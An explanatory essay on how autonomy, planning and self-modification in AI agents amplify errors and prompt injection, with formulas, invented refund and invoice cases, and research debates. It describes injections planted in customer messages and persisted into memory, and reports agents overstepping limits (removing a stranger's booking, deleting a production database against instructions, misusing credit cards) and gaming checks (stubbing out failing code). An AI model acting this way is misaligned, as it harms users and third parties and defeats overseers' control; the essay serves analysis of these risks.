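# How autonomy, multi-step planning and self-modification amplify errors and manipulation in AI agents

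## How AI agents act, plan and change themselves

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) run in a loop so that it can work towards a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools to carry them out. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent asked to repair a program opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. Its user may see none of this until the work is finished. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million tool uses by agents built on the company's Claude models. Nearly half were for software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most.

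Unlike developers of ordinary software, developers of AI agents let a model choose the next step. The model can also change the plan partway through a task, and in some systems it can rewrite the memory, instructions or tools that shape its later work. Safety researchers worry that each of these abilities can turn a small mistake, or one instruction planted by an outsider, into much larger harm.

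### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains the loop that runs Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions. It first assembles a text, called the context, from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may touch, and the user's request. The model reads this text and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model only writes the request; the harness runs the command, adds the result to the context and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model replies without requesting a tool, which ends the turn.

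In Codex, each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a wrong conclusion from the third step is still in the text the model uses to choose its fortieth step. Outside material, such as a web page or a customer's email, enters the same context as a tool result, next to the output of trusted programs. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, and the model treats them as commands.

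Every model has a maximum length of context it can handle at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. That version may keep a mistake but drop the surrounding detail that would have exposed it. Choices about how to shorten the context are part of the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the harness limits how long a task an agent can complete more often than the model does.

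### Autonomy, plan revision and self-modification

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person approving its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades it by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, a coding agent that asks by default for approval of every action, support this separation. New users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent, although both groups had the same software. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so some of them had switched from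 approving each action to interrupting the agent as it worked.

An agent can be highly autonomous and still judge poorly when to stop. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner.

Plan revision means changing a task's remaining steps or sub-goals partway through the work. Codex has a built-in tool that the model calls to update a written task plan. Suppose an agent is moving a database and one test keeps failing. It might revise its plan by adding "find the cause of the failure" or by adding "switch off the test".

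Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to whatever shapes its later behaviour. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires the change to alter how the agent acts from then on, which rules out merely following an instruction for the length of a conversation. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is self-evolving only if some measure of success steers the changes and the agent itself decides when and what to change, with no person approving each step. That definition makes autonomy part of self-modification. Keeping the two separate is more useful here, since an agent can edit its own memory with a person's approval.

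A little notation makes the separation exact. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write an agent's changeable parts as

$$\theta = (\mathcal{M},\ mem,\ \mathcal{T},\ \mathcal{W}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $mem$ the memory, $\mathcal{T}$ the tools and $\mathcal{W}$ the workflow, that is, the fixed order in which the system calls its parts. Working on a task produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_k)$ of situations $s$ and actions $a$, followed by feedback $r$, which may be a score, a customer's rating or the agent's own critique. An update rule $f$ then yields the agent that meets the next task:

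$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r).$$

Self-modification occurs whenever the agent's own activity makes $\theta'$ differ from $\theta$. Plan revision changes the remaining actions in $\tau$ and can leave $\theta$ unchanged. Autonomy concerns who must consent before an action $a$ takes effect, so it does not appear in the formula. Lin and colleagues note that in some systems parts of $f$ are inside $\theta$, so the agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself.

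Each property can occur alone. An agent that sorts invoices every night by a fixed list of steps, unsupervised and with no memory of the night before, has only autonomy. A coding agent on default settings may revise its plan ten times in an hour while its user approves every command, so it replans with little autonomy. An assistant that proposes one new line for its memory file each evening, which its owner accepts or rejects, modifies itself with little autonomy and no replanning.

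### What an agent can change, and for how long

Self-modification can be routine, as it is in OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal assistants. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, lists the plain text files that define an OpenClaw agent: one for its identity, one for long-term memory, an operating manual that includes its safety rules, daily logs, and a description of each skill. The agent can edit all of them. Some of the lab's agents lacked email, so they installed and configured a mail program and wrote down the steps for later, without being told how.

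The table puts the changeable parts in rough order of how long a change lasts.

| What changes | How long the change tends to last | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the context | Until the session ends | Starting a new session |
| Long-term memory | Across sessions | Deleting or correcting the entry |
| Prompt files (identity, standing instructions) | Across sessions, with an effect on nearly every task | Restoring an earlier version of the file |
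| Tools | As long as the tool stays in use | Removing it, along with whatever now depends on it |
| Workflow | Until someone redesigns the system | Restoring the earlier design |
| Model weights (the numbers that training sets) | For the life of that model | Going back to an older copy of the whole model |

Notes in the context don't count as self-modification because they disappear when the session ends. Weights are at the bottom of the table because, as Lin and colleagues point out, nobody can precisely undo a single change to them, whereas a line of text is easy to delete once someone finds it. The order of the rows in between is less strict, since a forgotten memory entry may well last longer than a tool. Changes also move down the table. For example, an OpenClaw agent periodically reviews its daily logs and copies what seems important into long-term memory, and it can copy a misreading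 as easily as a fact.

### What amplification means

Amplification is a comparison. It occurs when the same initial error or manipulation causes more expected harm in an agent that has a given property than in one that lacks it. If $e$ is the initial error and $H$ the harm that follows, the amplification factor of a property is

$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[H \mid e,\ \text{with the property}]}{\mathbb{E}[H \mid e,\ \text{without it}]}.$$

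The frequency of errors is separate from $A$. If an agent makes twice as many mistakes but each does as much damage as before, the agent is less reliable and its $A$ is unchanged. Total damage may also rise even when an agent makes half as many mistakes, if each one spreads further.

Published figures do not always reflect this distinction. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines an amplification factor for a group of agents as the group's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. If ten agents work on separate subtasks, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, and any one error spoils the result, the group fails with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. This gives a factor of about 8, even though no individual error is worse, because there are more places for an error to occur. The paper also cites measured factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently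 and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator, which may likewise reflect more chances for error rather than worse errors.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) comes closer to the sense of amplification used here. The experimenters planted a false item in the first of four agents that passed work along a chain. The item contaminated the first agent's output in 40 of 100 runs and the last agent's in 75, a 1.9-fold increase along the chain from one fixed starting point. When the experimenters put a check at each handover, contamination of the final output fell to zero.

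An error can do more harm through four channels.

**An early mistake causes further errors** by changing the situation in which the agent makes its later decisions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how flawed intermediate results re-enter the context and distort later planning. For example, an agent that mistakes a column of euros for dollars will compute wrong totals and recommend a budget based on them, even though each later step is sound in itself.

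**Errors reach more systems.** *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a traceable error in one agent's instructions and measured the fraction of connected agents that adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, this fraction rose in steps as the error moved along. In the paper's mathematical model, repeated exposure raises the chance of adoption. As an invented example, if each neighbour that holds the error has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing it on, an agent with three such neighbours has about a 66 per cent chance of adopting it.

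A successful prompt injection lasts longer in an agent that can modify itself. In an agent that cannot, the injection compromises one session and a reset clears it. Lin and colleagues contrast this with an agent that can write the same injection into its memory, its weights or a newly made tool, after which the attacker no longer needs access.

Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of tool uses on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. The longest and most complex work therefore tends to get the least supervision, so people find problems in it later.

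### An invented example: the refund agent

The following case and its numbers are invented. An online shop has an agent that handles 200 refund requests a day. Ten of them are for large sums, and the agent should refuse four of those ten because they break the shop's rules. One morning the agent misreads a line in the help pages. Its context now contains the false statement that large refunds are pre-approved, and the model acts on that statement. The agent starts a new session every day and does not repeat the misreading.

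Suppose first that a person approves each refund, catches nine out of ten wrong ones, and corrects the agent at the first catch. The expected number of wrong refunds paid is $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11, and in most cases the shop loses nothing.

If the agent acts alone until a review at the end of the day, it pays out 4 wrong refunds. Removing the approval step multiplies the damage from the same misreading by 36.

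Now let the agent save the belief to its long-term memory, in a shop that only audits its refunds once a month. Four wrong refunds a day for 30 days make 120. Two things have changed at once here, the memory and the interval between checks, and it helps to separate them:

| Wrong refunds from one misreading | Daily review | Monthly audit |
|---|---|---|
| The belief ends with the session | 4 | 4 |
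| The agent saves the belief to memory | 4 | 120 |

The two changes cause damage only in combination. Memory has an amplification factor of 30 under the monthly audit and 1 under the daily review, if the reviewer also deletes the memory entry. A reviewer who reverses the four payments but leaves the entry in place will have four more to reverse the next evening.

The other two channels increase the bottom-right figure of 120. If five such agents share one memory and each has the same workload, together they wrongly pay 600 requests in the month. If a single agent starts to treat its own past payments as precedent, and from the sixteenth day wrongly pays 8 requests a day instead of 4, its total for the month is 180.

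These sums also apply when the false belief comes from manipulation rather than an honest misreading. A customer could write, in the middle of a complaint, that management has pre-approved all large refunds. If the model treats that sentence as fact, it enters the context, is subject to the same approval step, and is stored in the same memory file until the same audit. The counts are again 0.11, 4 and 120. Developers already expect such attempts. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names refund approval as a typical job for an agent, illustrates its safety filters with a message that orders a $1,000 refund, and advises human oversight of large refunds. But an attacker can also choose the wording most likely to work and send twenty claims instead of one, so the count can exceed four a day.

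The belief can also arise without a misreading or an attacker. Shao and colleagues describe a service agent whose memory links refunds with good customer ratings. The agent starts offering refunds that nobody requested.

People who agree on these mechanics still disagree about where the main danger lies. Some place it in autonomy itself. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), for example, argue in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* that risk escalates as agents gain independence. Others expect better models and better-built systems to solve most of the problem. A third group thinks agents amplify wrong aims more than mistakes.

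## The case that autonomy itself makes agents dangerous

Researchers who place the danger in autonomy hold that risk rises with the control a person hands to an agent, however good the model is. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, set out an early version of this view. They avoid a yes-or-no definition of an agent and name four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

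- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if built to achieve one measurable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time.

Autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots are highly autonomous and run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues do not count them as agents because they affect only the product they are making. The paper also distinguishes agency from bugs. A system can do harm while working as its developers built it, so fixing its mistakes would not be enough to prevent harm.

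### How the argument runs

Every approval is a chance to catch an error. Suppose an agent takes $n$ consequential actions, each is wrong with probability $p$, and a reviewer stops a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones. The expected number of errors that take effect is

$$E = n\,p\,(1-c).$$

Suppose an agent takes $n$ actions, each wrong with probability $p$, and a reviewer who must approve each action catches a fraction $c$ of the errors. On average, $np(1-c)$ errors get through. Without the reviewer, $np$ do, so removing approval multiplies the errors by $1/(1-c)$. That factor is 10 for a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten, and 2 for one who catches half. It doesn't depend on $p$, so although a better model makes fewer mistakes, losing the reviewer multiplies the errors that get through by the same factor, as long as $c$ stays the same.

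More careful instructions can't fully replace the missing approvals, because goals are always underspecified. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare the problem to drafting laws. Nobody has managed to write laws without loopholes, and people with something to gain work hard to find them. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes a minor recent case in which an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class, without specifying how. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the waiting list.

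A chatbot could only have described the flaw, and the man could then have declined to use it. The agent acted before he had that choice. An approval prompt might have prevented this, but only if it had made clear that the agent was about to remove somebody else.

Planning widens the gap between instruction and outcome. An agent with 20 possible actions at each of 10 steps can follow about ten trillion different paths, and developers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Steps that are harmless individually may also combine into something harmful. Chan and colleagues point out that the freedom to choose a path is a large part of what makes agents useful, because a system that chooses its own method searches more solutions than its designers could and sometimes finds a better one. Their example is a move that the program AlphaGo played in its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol,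 which confused onlookers and came in a position nobody had examined beforehand.

### Grading the control that people hand over

Engineers graded automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. Scales for AI differ in what they measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one by Morris and colleagues that ties higher autonomy to progress towards human-level AI. Feng and colleagues hold the model and its tools fixed and vary only the user's role. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, consider how much of the program's flow the model controls.

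| Scale | Third-highest level | Second-highest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The agent leads and consults the user about preferences and expertise | The user only resolves blockers and approves risky actions | The user can watch, and can switch everything off |
| Mirsky | The agent works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | The agent works alone within constraints, and a person can override it | The agent works alone in all conditions |
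| Mitchell and colleagues | The model chooses tools and their inputs | The model decides which steps to take and when to stop | The model writes and runs new code |

One product can sit at quite different heights on these scales. A coding agent that writes new programs and runs each only with its user's consent fits the top description in the last row, while its user still has a good deal of control by Feng and colleagues' measure. (The 2025 paper's fuller definition of a fully autonomous agent adds that the code goes beyond predefined constraints, which excludes some of these products.)

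Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, then sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They judged that risk grows with autonomy for nine of these values, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy, and that autonomy brings both benefits and risks for the other five, such as efficiency and assistance. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommend systems that leave people some control. Their argument about where risk should rise is informed, but without measured rates of harm at each level of autonomy, it cannot show how steeply risk rises.

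Their best-known illustration is a false nuclear alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the mistake. Both the people and the second source of information mattered, because an officer with only the faulty screen would have had much less to go on.

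### An alternative without agency

Bengio and colleagues take the argument furthest by proposing advanced AI that is not an agent. They divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Developers can make a system less of an agent by reducing any of these. The proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but removes the goals. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions with probabilities.

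Such a system could help scientists design experiments. It could also check ordinary agents. When an agent proposes action $a$ in situation $x$, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, x) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the level of risk that people have agreed to tolerate.

A predictor can easily be turned into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask the Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again, which would make the predictor part of an agent loop. The proposal therefore also depends on security and law to control who may use the system, and for what.

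Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this work, has since become more hopeful about the remedy. In January, Fortune (2026) described his view that developers could safely build and constrain more capable systems on top of an honest core with no agenda. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for such a predictor, from a team he led. He remains as wary of agents as before. In September, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* responded to a summer of incidents in which agents escaped containment, cheated and coordinated cyberattacks. It discusses these incidents as misalignment, which brings him close to those who see wrong aims as the main danger.

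### Does autonomy cause harm or remove a safeguard?

In the formula above, autonomy lowers $c$, because nobody is checking, and often raises $n$, because the agent no longer waits for anyone. It does not change the error rate $p$, because mistakes come from other sources, such as the model, the instruction or an attacker. The argument therefore shows only that autonomy removes a safeguard and gives errors more chances to occur.

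Expected damage goes up either way, so this distinction hardly matters to a user deciding whether to switch on automatic approval. But it greatly affects the choice of remedy, because a different safeguard can replace a missing one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the effect of autonomy depends on access limits, task boundaries and ways to interrupt the agent. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that does calculations in the background all day without supervision. It is highly autonomous but can do very little damage because it has only a calculator. Similarly, an agent under Bengio's own guardrail could act without any person's approval, and its designers would still consider it much safer than an unchecked one.

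The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit seems weaker where failures do little harm. Axios reports that Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematics problem after working through 650 failed ideas, with a human overseer who mostly offered encouragement. A failed idea in mathematics uses up computing time but does little other harm. Feng and colleagues allow for fully autonomous agents in closed environments partly for this reason, and partly because a user who doesn't understand very complex material may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

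Incident records support the argument somewhat, but less than one might expect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 261 incidents in which an agent went beyond what its user had delegated. Of these, 170 occurred within a single exchange with a less autonomous system, and 91 occurred in work where agents moved across applications and made more decisions alone. In another category, 36 of 81 incidents involved agents that kept working without input at each step, so users had fewer chances to intervene. These counts confirm that the mechanism operates, but they cannot establish that autonomous agents fail more often, because nobody knows how many tasks of either kind ended without incident.

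Requiring a person to approve each action would do little to prevent some of the harms that worry Chan and colleagues. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A landlord who approved each recommended rent would probably have seen nothing wrong with it, because the harm appears only when many such decisions add up.

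### The objection that approvals are careless

If people approve whatever an agent proposes, $c$ is close to zero and removing those people changes almost nothing. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping. They conclude that if a user will let an agent do something dangerous with one simple approval, that agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

The most developed reply is *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), written in part by two of the people who made the 2025 case against full autonomy. It accepts that people often approve agents' actions carelessly, but argues that agents contribute to this. The paper builds on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when something goes wrong. A user of an AI agent must follow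 long streams of text and judge each decision as an expert would, while also doing their own work. Under that load, experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says.

On this account, $c$ falls as people delegate more. It may fall further if developers train models on user approval, because a tired reviewer rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next model may then produce more of them. Much of the evidence comes from related fields, including older studies of automation, work on chatbots and self-reports by programmers. The paper describes the training loop as a possibility and reports no observations of it.

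The 2026 paper changes the remedy more than the diagnosis. The recommendation in 2025 was to keep people in control, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi now say that current ways of doing so wear people out, which weakens the case for today's semi-autonomous systems. They want reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, check related actions in batches, and rotate between tasks. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches, which would measure $c$ directly.

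A reviewer's carelessness can be a reason to give an agent more autonomy. Suppose an agent performs 200 actions a day, ten of which are consequential, and one of those ten is wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 20 per cent of errors when approving all 200 actions, but 90 per cent when approving only the ten. On average, the reviewer would miss 0.8 harmful actions a day when approving everything and 0.1 when approving only the ten, even though the agent would take the other 190 actions without approval. The difficulty is that a person or system must first identify the ten consequential actions.

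### When permission outruns judgement

An agent must often decide for itself when to stop and ask a human. The mismatch argument is that people may give an agent more independence than it can handle, given its ability to recognise those moments. On Mirsky's scale of autonomy, a level-2 system handles well-defined sub-tasks by itself, like a robot vacuum that needs help with a new obstacle. A level-3 system must also decide when to hand back control. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound alone but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. *Agents of Chaos* applied this scale to its OpenClaw agents and concluded that they took level-4 actions, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, with a level-2 understanding.

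This argument is better than the general case against autonomy because it identifies which agents to worry about. An agent with poor judgement does limited damage if it has few permissions, and wide permissions would be tolerable if the agent reliably knew its limits. The argument also explains why a very capable agent can still be dangerous, since it can be good at a task and fail to notice that the task has changed. The agents in the study often requested detailed instructions even when told to act on their own, but did not reliably ask when it mattered. However, the ratings are the researchers' own judgement of agents built on two models from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

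Operators can narrow the gap by granting agents less autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose a test that starts with the agent working alone and adds user involvement, level by level, until the agent succeeds. An independent body could then certify the highest level of autonomy for that agent with its particular model, tools and environment. The test's most serious weakness for the mismatch argument is that it scores completed tasks. An agent that finished every task but deleted something important along the way could pass at the top level unless the scoring counted the deletion. Changing the agent's tools would also invalidate the certificate, so an agent that installs its own tools could void it mid-task.

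The other option is to improve the agent's judgement, and Mirsky wants more autonomy in some cases. A guide dog protects its owner by refusing to lead them in front of a car, and Mirsky would like artificial teammates to be able to disobey in a similar way. At level 4, though, disobedience means breaking the constraints that people set. Mirsky imagines a warehouse robot that crosses its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. If the robot wrongly detected a fire, it would carry explosives out of the only area where its owners had judged it safe to operate. *Agents of Chaos* doubts that better software around the model is enough to close the gap between permission and judgement.

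## The case that better models and better systems will solve the problem

On a more optimistic view, amplification is ordinary unreliability, which engineers have already reduced in cars and aircraft and can reduce in agents too. The capability argument for this view is that stronger models make fewer errors and notice more of those they do make. The design argument is that the harm from an error depends on the agent's permissions, tests and harness, which people choose. In the earlier notation, better models mostly make the initial error $e$ rarer, and better design reduces the harm $H$ that follows.

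### Fewer errors per step

Even a small error rate can ruin a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, analyse a simplified case in which a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and any single error spoils the whole task. The model then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, so the longest task it can finish with success rate $s$ has

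$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With even odds of success, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right can manage about 693. On a test of single steps, that improvement would look like less than one percentage point. Noticing errors helps in the same way. If the weaker model repaired nine in ten of its mistakes before they did any damage, it would also reach nearly 700 steps.

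Real agents don't make errors this neatly, but they now finish very long pieces of work. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* surveys ten long projects, including a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run) and a web browser. It also adds a new one, in which an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. daily.dev's summary, *Open world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, reports that the agent did this almost unaided for about $1,000 and made two errors.

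### The port of Bun to Rust

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes by Bun's developers had caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that agents running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 ported all 535,496 lines in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, at a cost of about $165,000. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

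Sumner began with three files before running the agents on all 1,448. One Claude agent translated each file and two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so it ran unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux it contains 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million checks. The agents had not deleted or skipped any tests, and Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming by hand that the tests were really running.

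One engineer, Sumner, supervised all this, mostly by reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, agents started running version-control commands that interfered with each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours the problem stopped.

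Nineteen known faults still got past the reviewers and the tests. In one, a line that looked the same in both languages behaved differently because Rust leaves that kind of line out of the build that users receive. The developers' own build worked, which hid the fault. The team has since fixed all 19, and by July the new version had also fixed 128 bugs from the old one.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the result. But one outside company, Prisma, tested the port against memory leaks and connection failures it had run into with the old version, and found that the new version handled them.

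The port strongly supports the claim that agents can finish huge tasks, but how much of the credit belongs to the model is less clear. Sumner explicitly rejected asking for a rewrite without mistakes and hoping for the best, and his rules and reviewers stopped several errors from spreading. Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between model and harness as an open problem.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

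Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the design argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A more capable system gains power only if people give it power or fail to stop it from taking power. They therefore want most defences to focus on preventing capability from turning into power.

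Engineers already have many such defences. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt operations when some measure crosses a safety threshold, fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and designers can make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role for human approval of every action, because either people start to rubber-stamp the requests or the product loses out to a faster but less safe one. Critics of autonomy share this worry, but Narayanan and Kapoor respond with other forms of control, such as audits and monitoring that brings in a person when needed.

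The hypothetical refund agent fits this argument. The same misreading cost the shop almost nothing when a person approved each refund but led to four wrong payments without that approval, and nobody could have predicted the difference by studying the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. A model that helps write a persuasive email usually can't distinguish a marketer's request from a fraudster's. A reply from the same year, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that some safety measures do belong in the model and that the skill is in choosing the right place for each. The two sides have since moved closer. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, described alignment as one part of a broad portfolio of defences.

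As part of the design argument, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an agent with consequential decisions only after it has proved itself in less important work. In their example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

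### Average success is not reliability

Some of the best evidence against relying on capability alone comes from the same researchers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues measured how agents fail as well as how often. They tested 14 models on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

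Over 18 months of model releases, average accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the request. On the research tasks, newer models were mostly worse at telling their successes from their failures, which agents need to do to know when to ask for help.

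Two agents with the same accuracy may not be equally ready to work alone. Suppose that each processes 90 per cent of a company's invoices correctly. If one always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, the company can send those to a person and automate the rest. If the other fails on a different tenth every day, someone has to check every invoice.

Supporters of the capability argument could reply that good enough models will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep moving to harder ones. Their safety results were more encouraging, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules and serious violations being rare. However, the study ends with models from late 2025, so it doesn't show whether models like the one that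 ported Bun have closed the gap.

A high success rate can also hide harm done along the way. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor et al. (2026) inspected agent logs and found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. They also found that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which counts against the hope that more reasoning steadily removes errors.

### Fewer failures can cost more

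When an agent improves, people tend to give it longer tasks and wider permissions, which can increase the average loss per failure. Expected loss is the probability of failure times that average, so it rises if the average loss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to process routine invoices. The agent fails on 1 task in 100, and each failure costs $500, so the expected loss is $5 per task. A new model fails on only 1 task in 1,000. The company is impressed and lets it negotiate with suppliers and pay them directly, and now a failure costs $10,000. The expected loss has become

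$$0.001 \times \$10{,}000 = \$10.$$

The failure rate has fallen tenfold, but the loss per failure has risen twentyfold, so the expected loss has doubled. A chart of average success would show only the improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

| Agent | Failure rate | Loss per failure | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, routine invoices | 1 in 100 | $500 | $5 |
| New model, direct payments | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 |
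| New model, losses capped | 1 in 1,000 | At most $2,000 | At most $2 |

Proponents of the design argument can point to the bottom row. The loss per failure rose because the company widened the permissions, not because it changed the model. The company could have limited payments so that no single failure cost more than $2,000, and any limit below $5,000 would have left it better off than with the old model. But the limit also blocks some of the work that made the new model attractive. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, though they expect the resulting risks to act as a check on how much control people give up.

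Rare failures weaken that check. In a trial of 300 tasks, the old model has about a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once, so the company would probably learn what a failure looks like. The new model has about a 74 per cent chance of completing the same trial without a failure. Testing an agent on low-stakes work therefore becomes less informative as the agent improves, unless the company runs much longer trials or deliberately provokes failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent should not get a high mark for its average.

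### Work that is hard to check

Bun was an unusually easy project to check. The agents had a complete working program to copy and more than a million automatic checks on the result. They also worked on a separate copy of the code, so most mistakes wasted only time and computing power. An agent that negotiates a contract or answers patients' questions has no equivalent test suite, and nobody can take back a bad message once the recipient has acted on it.

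Supporters of the design argument can answer that people build such checks when they need them. Bun's test suite took years to build, and the reviewing agents found faults by reading code without running it, which could also work for contracts or letters. The iPhone app is some evidence that agents can finish work beyond programming, since publishing it involved many steps outside the code. But the app was simple, and two errors would matter more in a hospital. For work without a clear right answer, the case for better engineering still rests mostly on predictions.

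### Whether developers will do the engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide much of the incentive to install safeguards, because poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo combined a cautious approach with commercial success, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Their counterexample is social media, where harm is hard to trace to a particular product and companies arguably neglected safety. Agents could resemble either case. When Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, despite instructions not to make such changes, the cause was obvious, but thousands of slightly unfair refund decisions would be much harder to trace.

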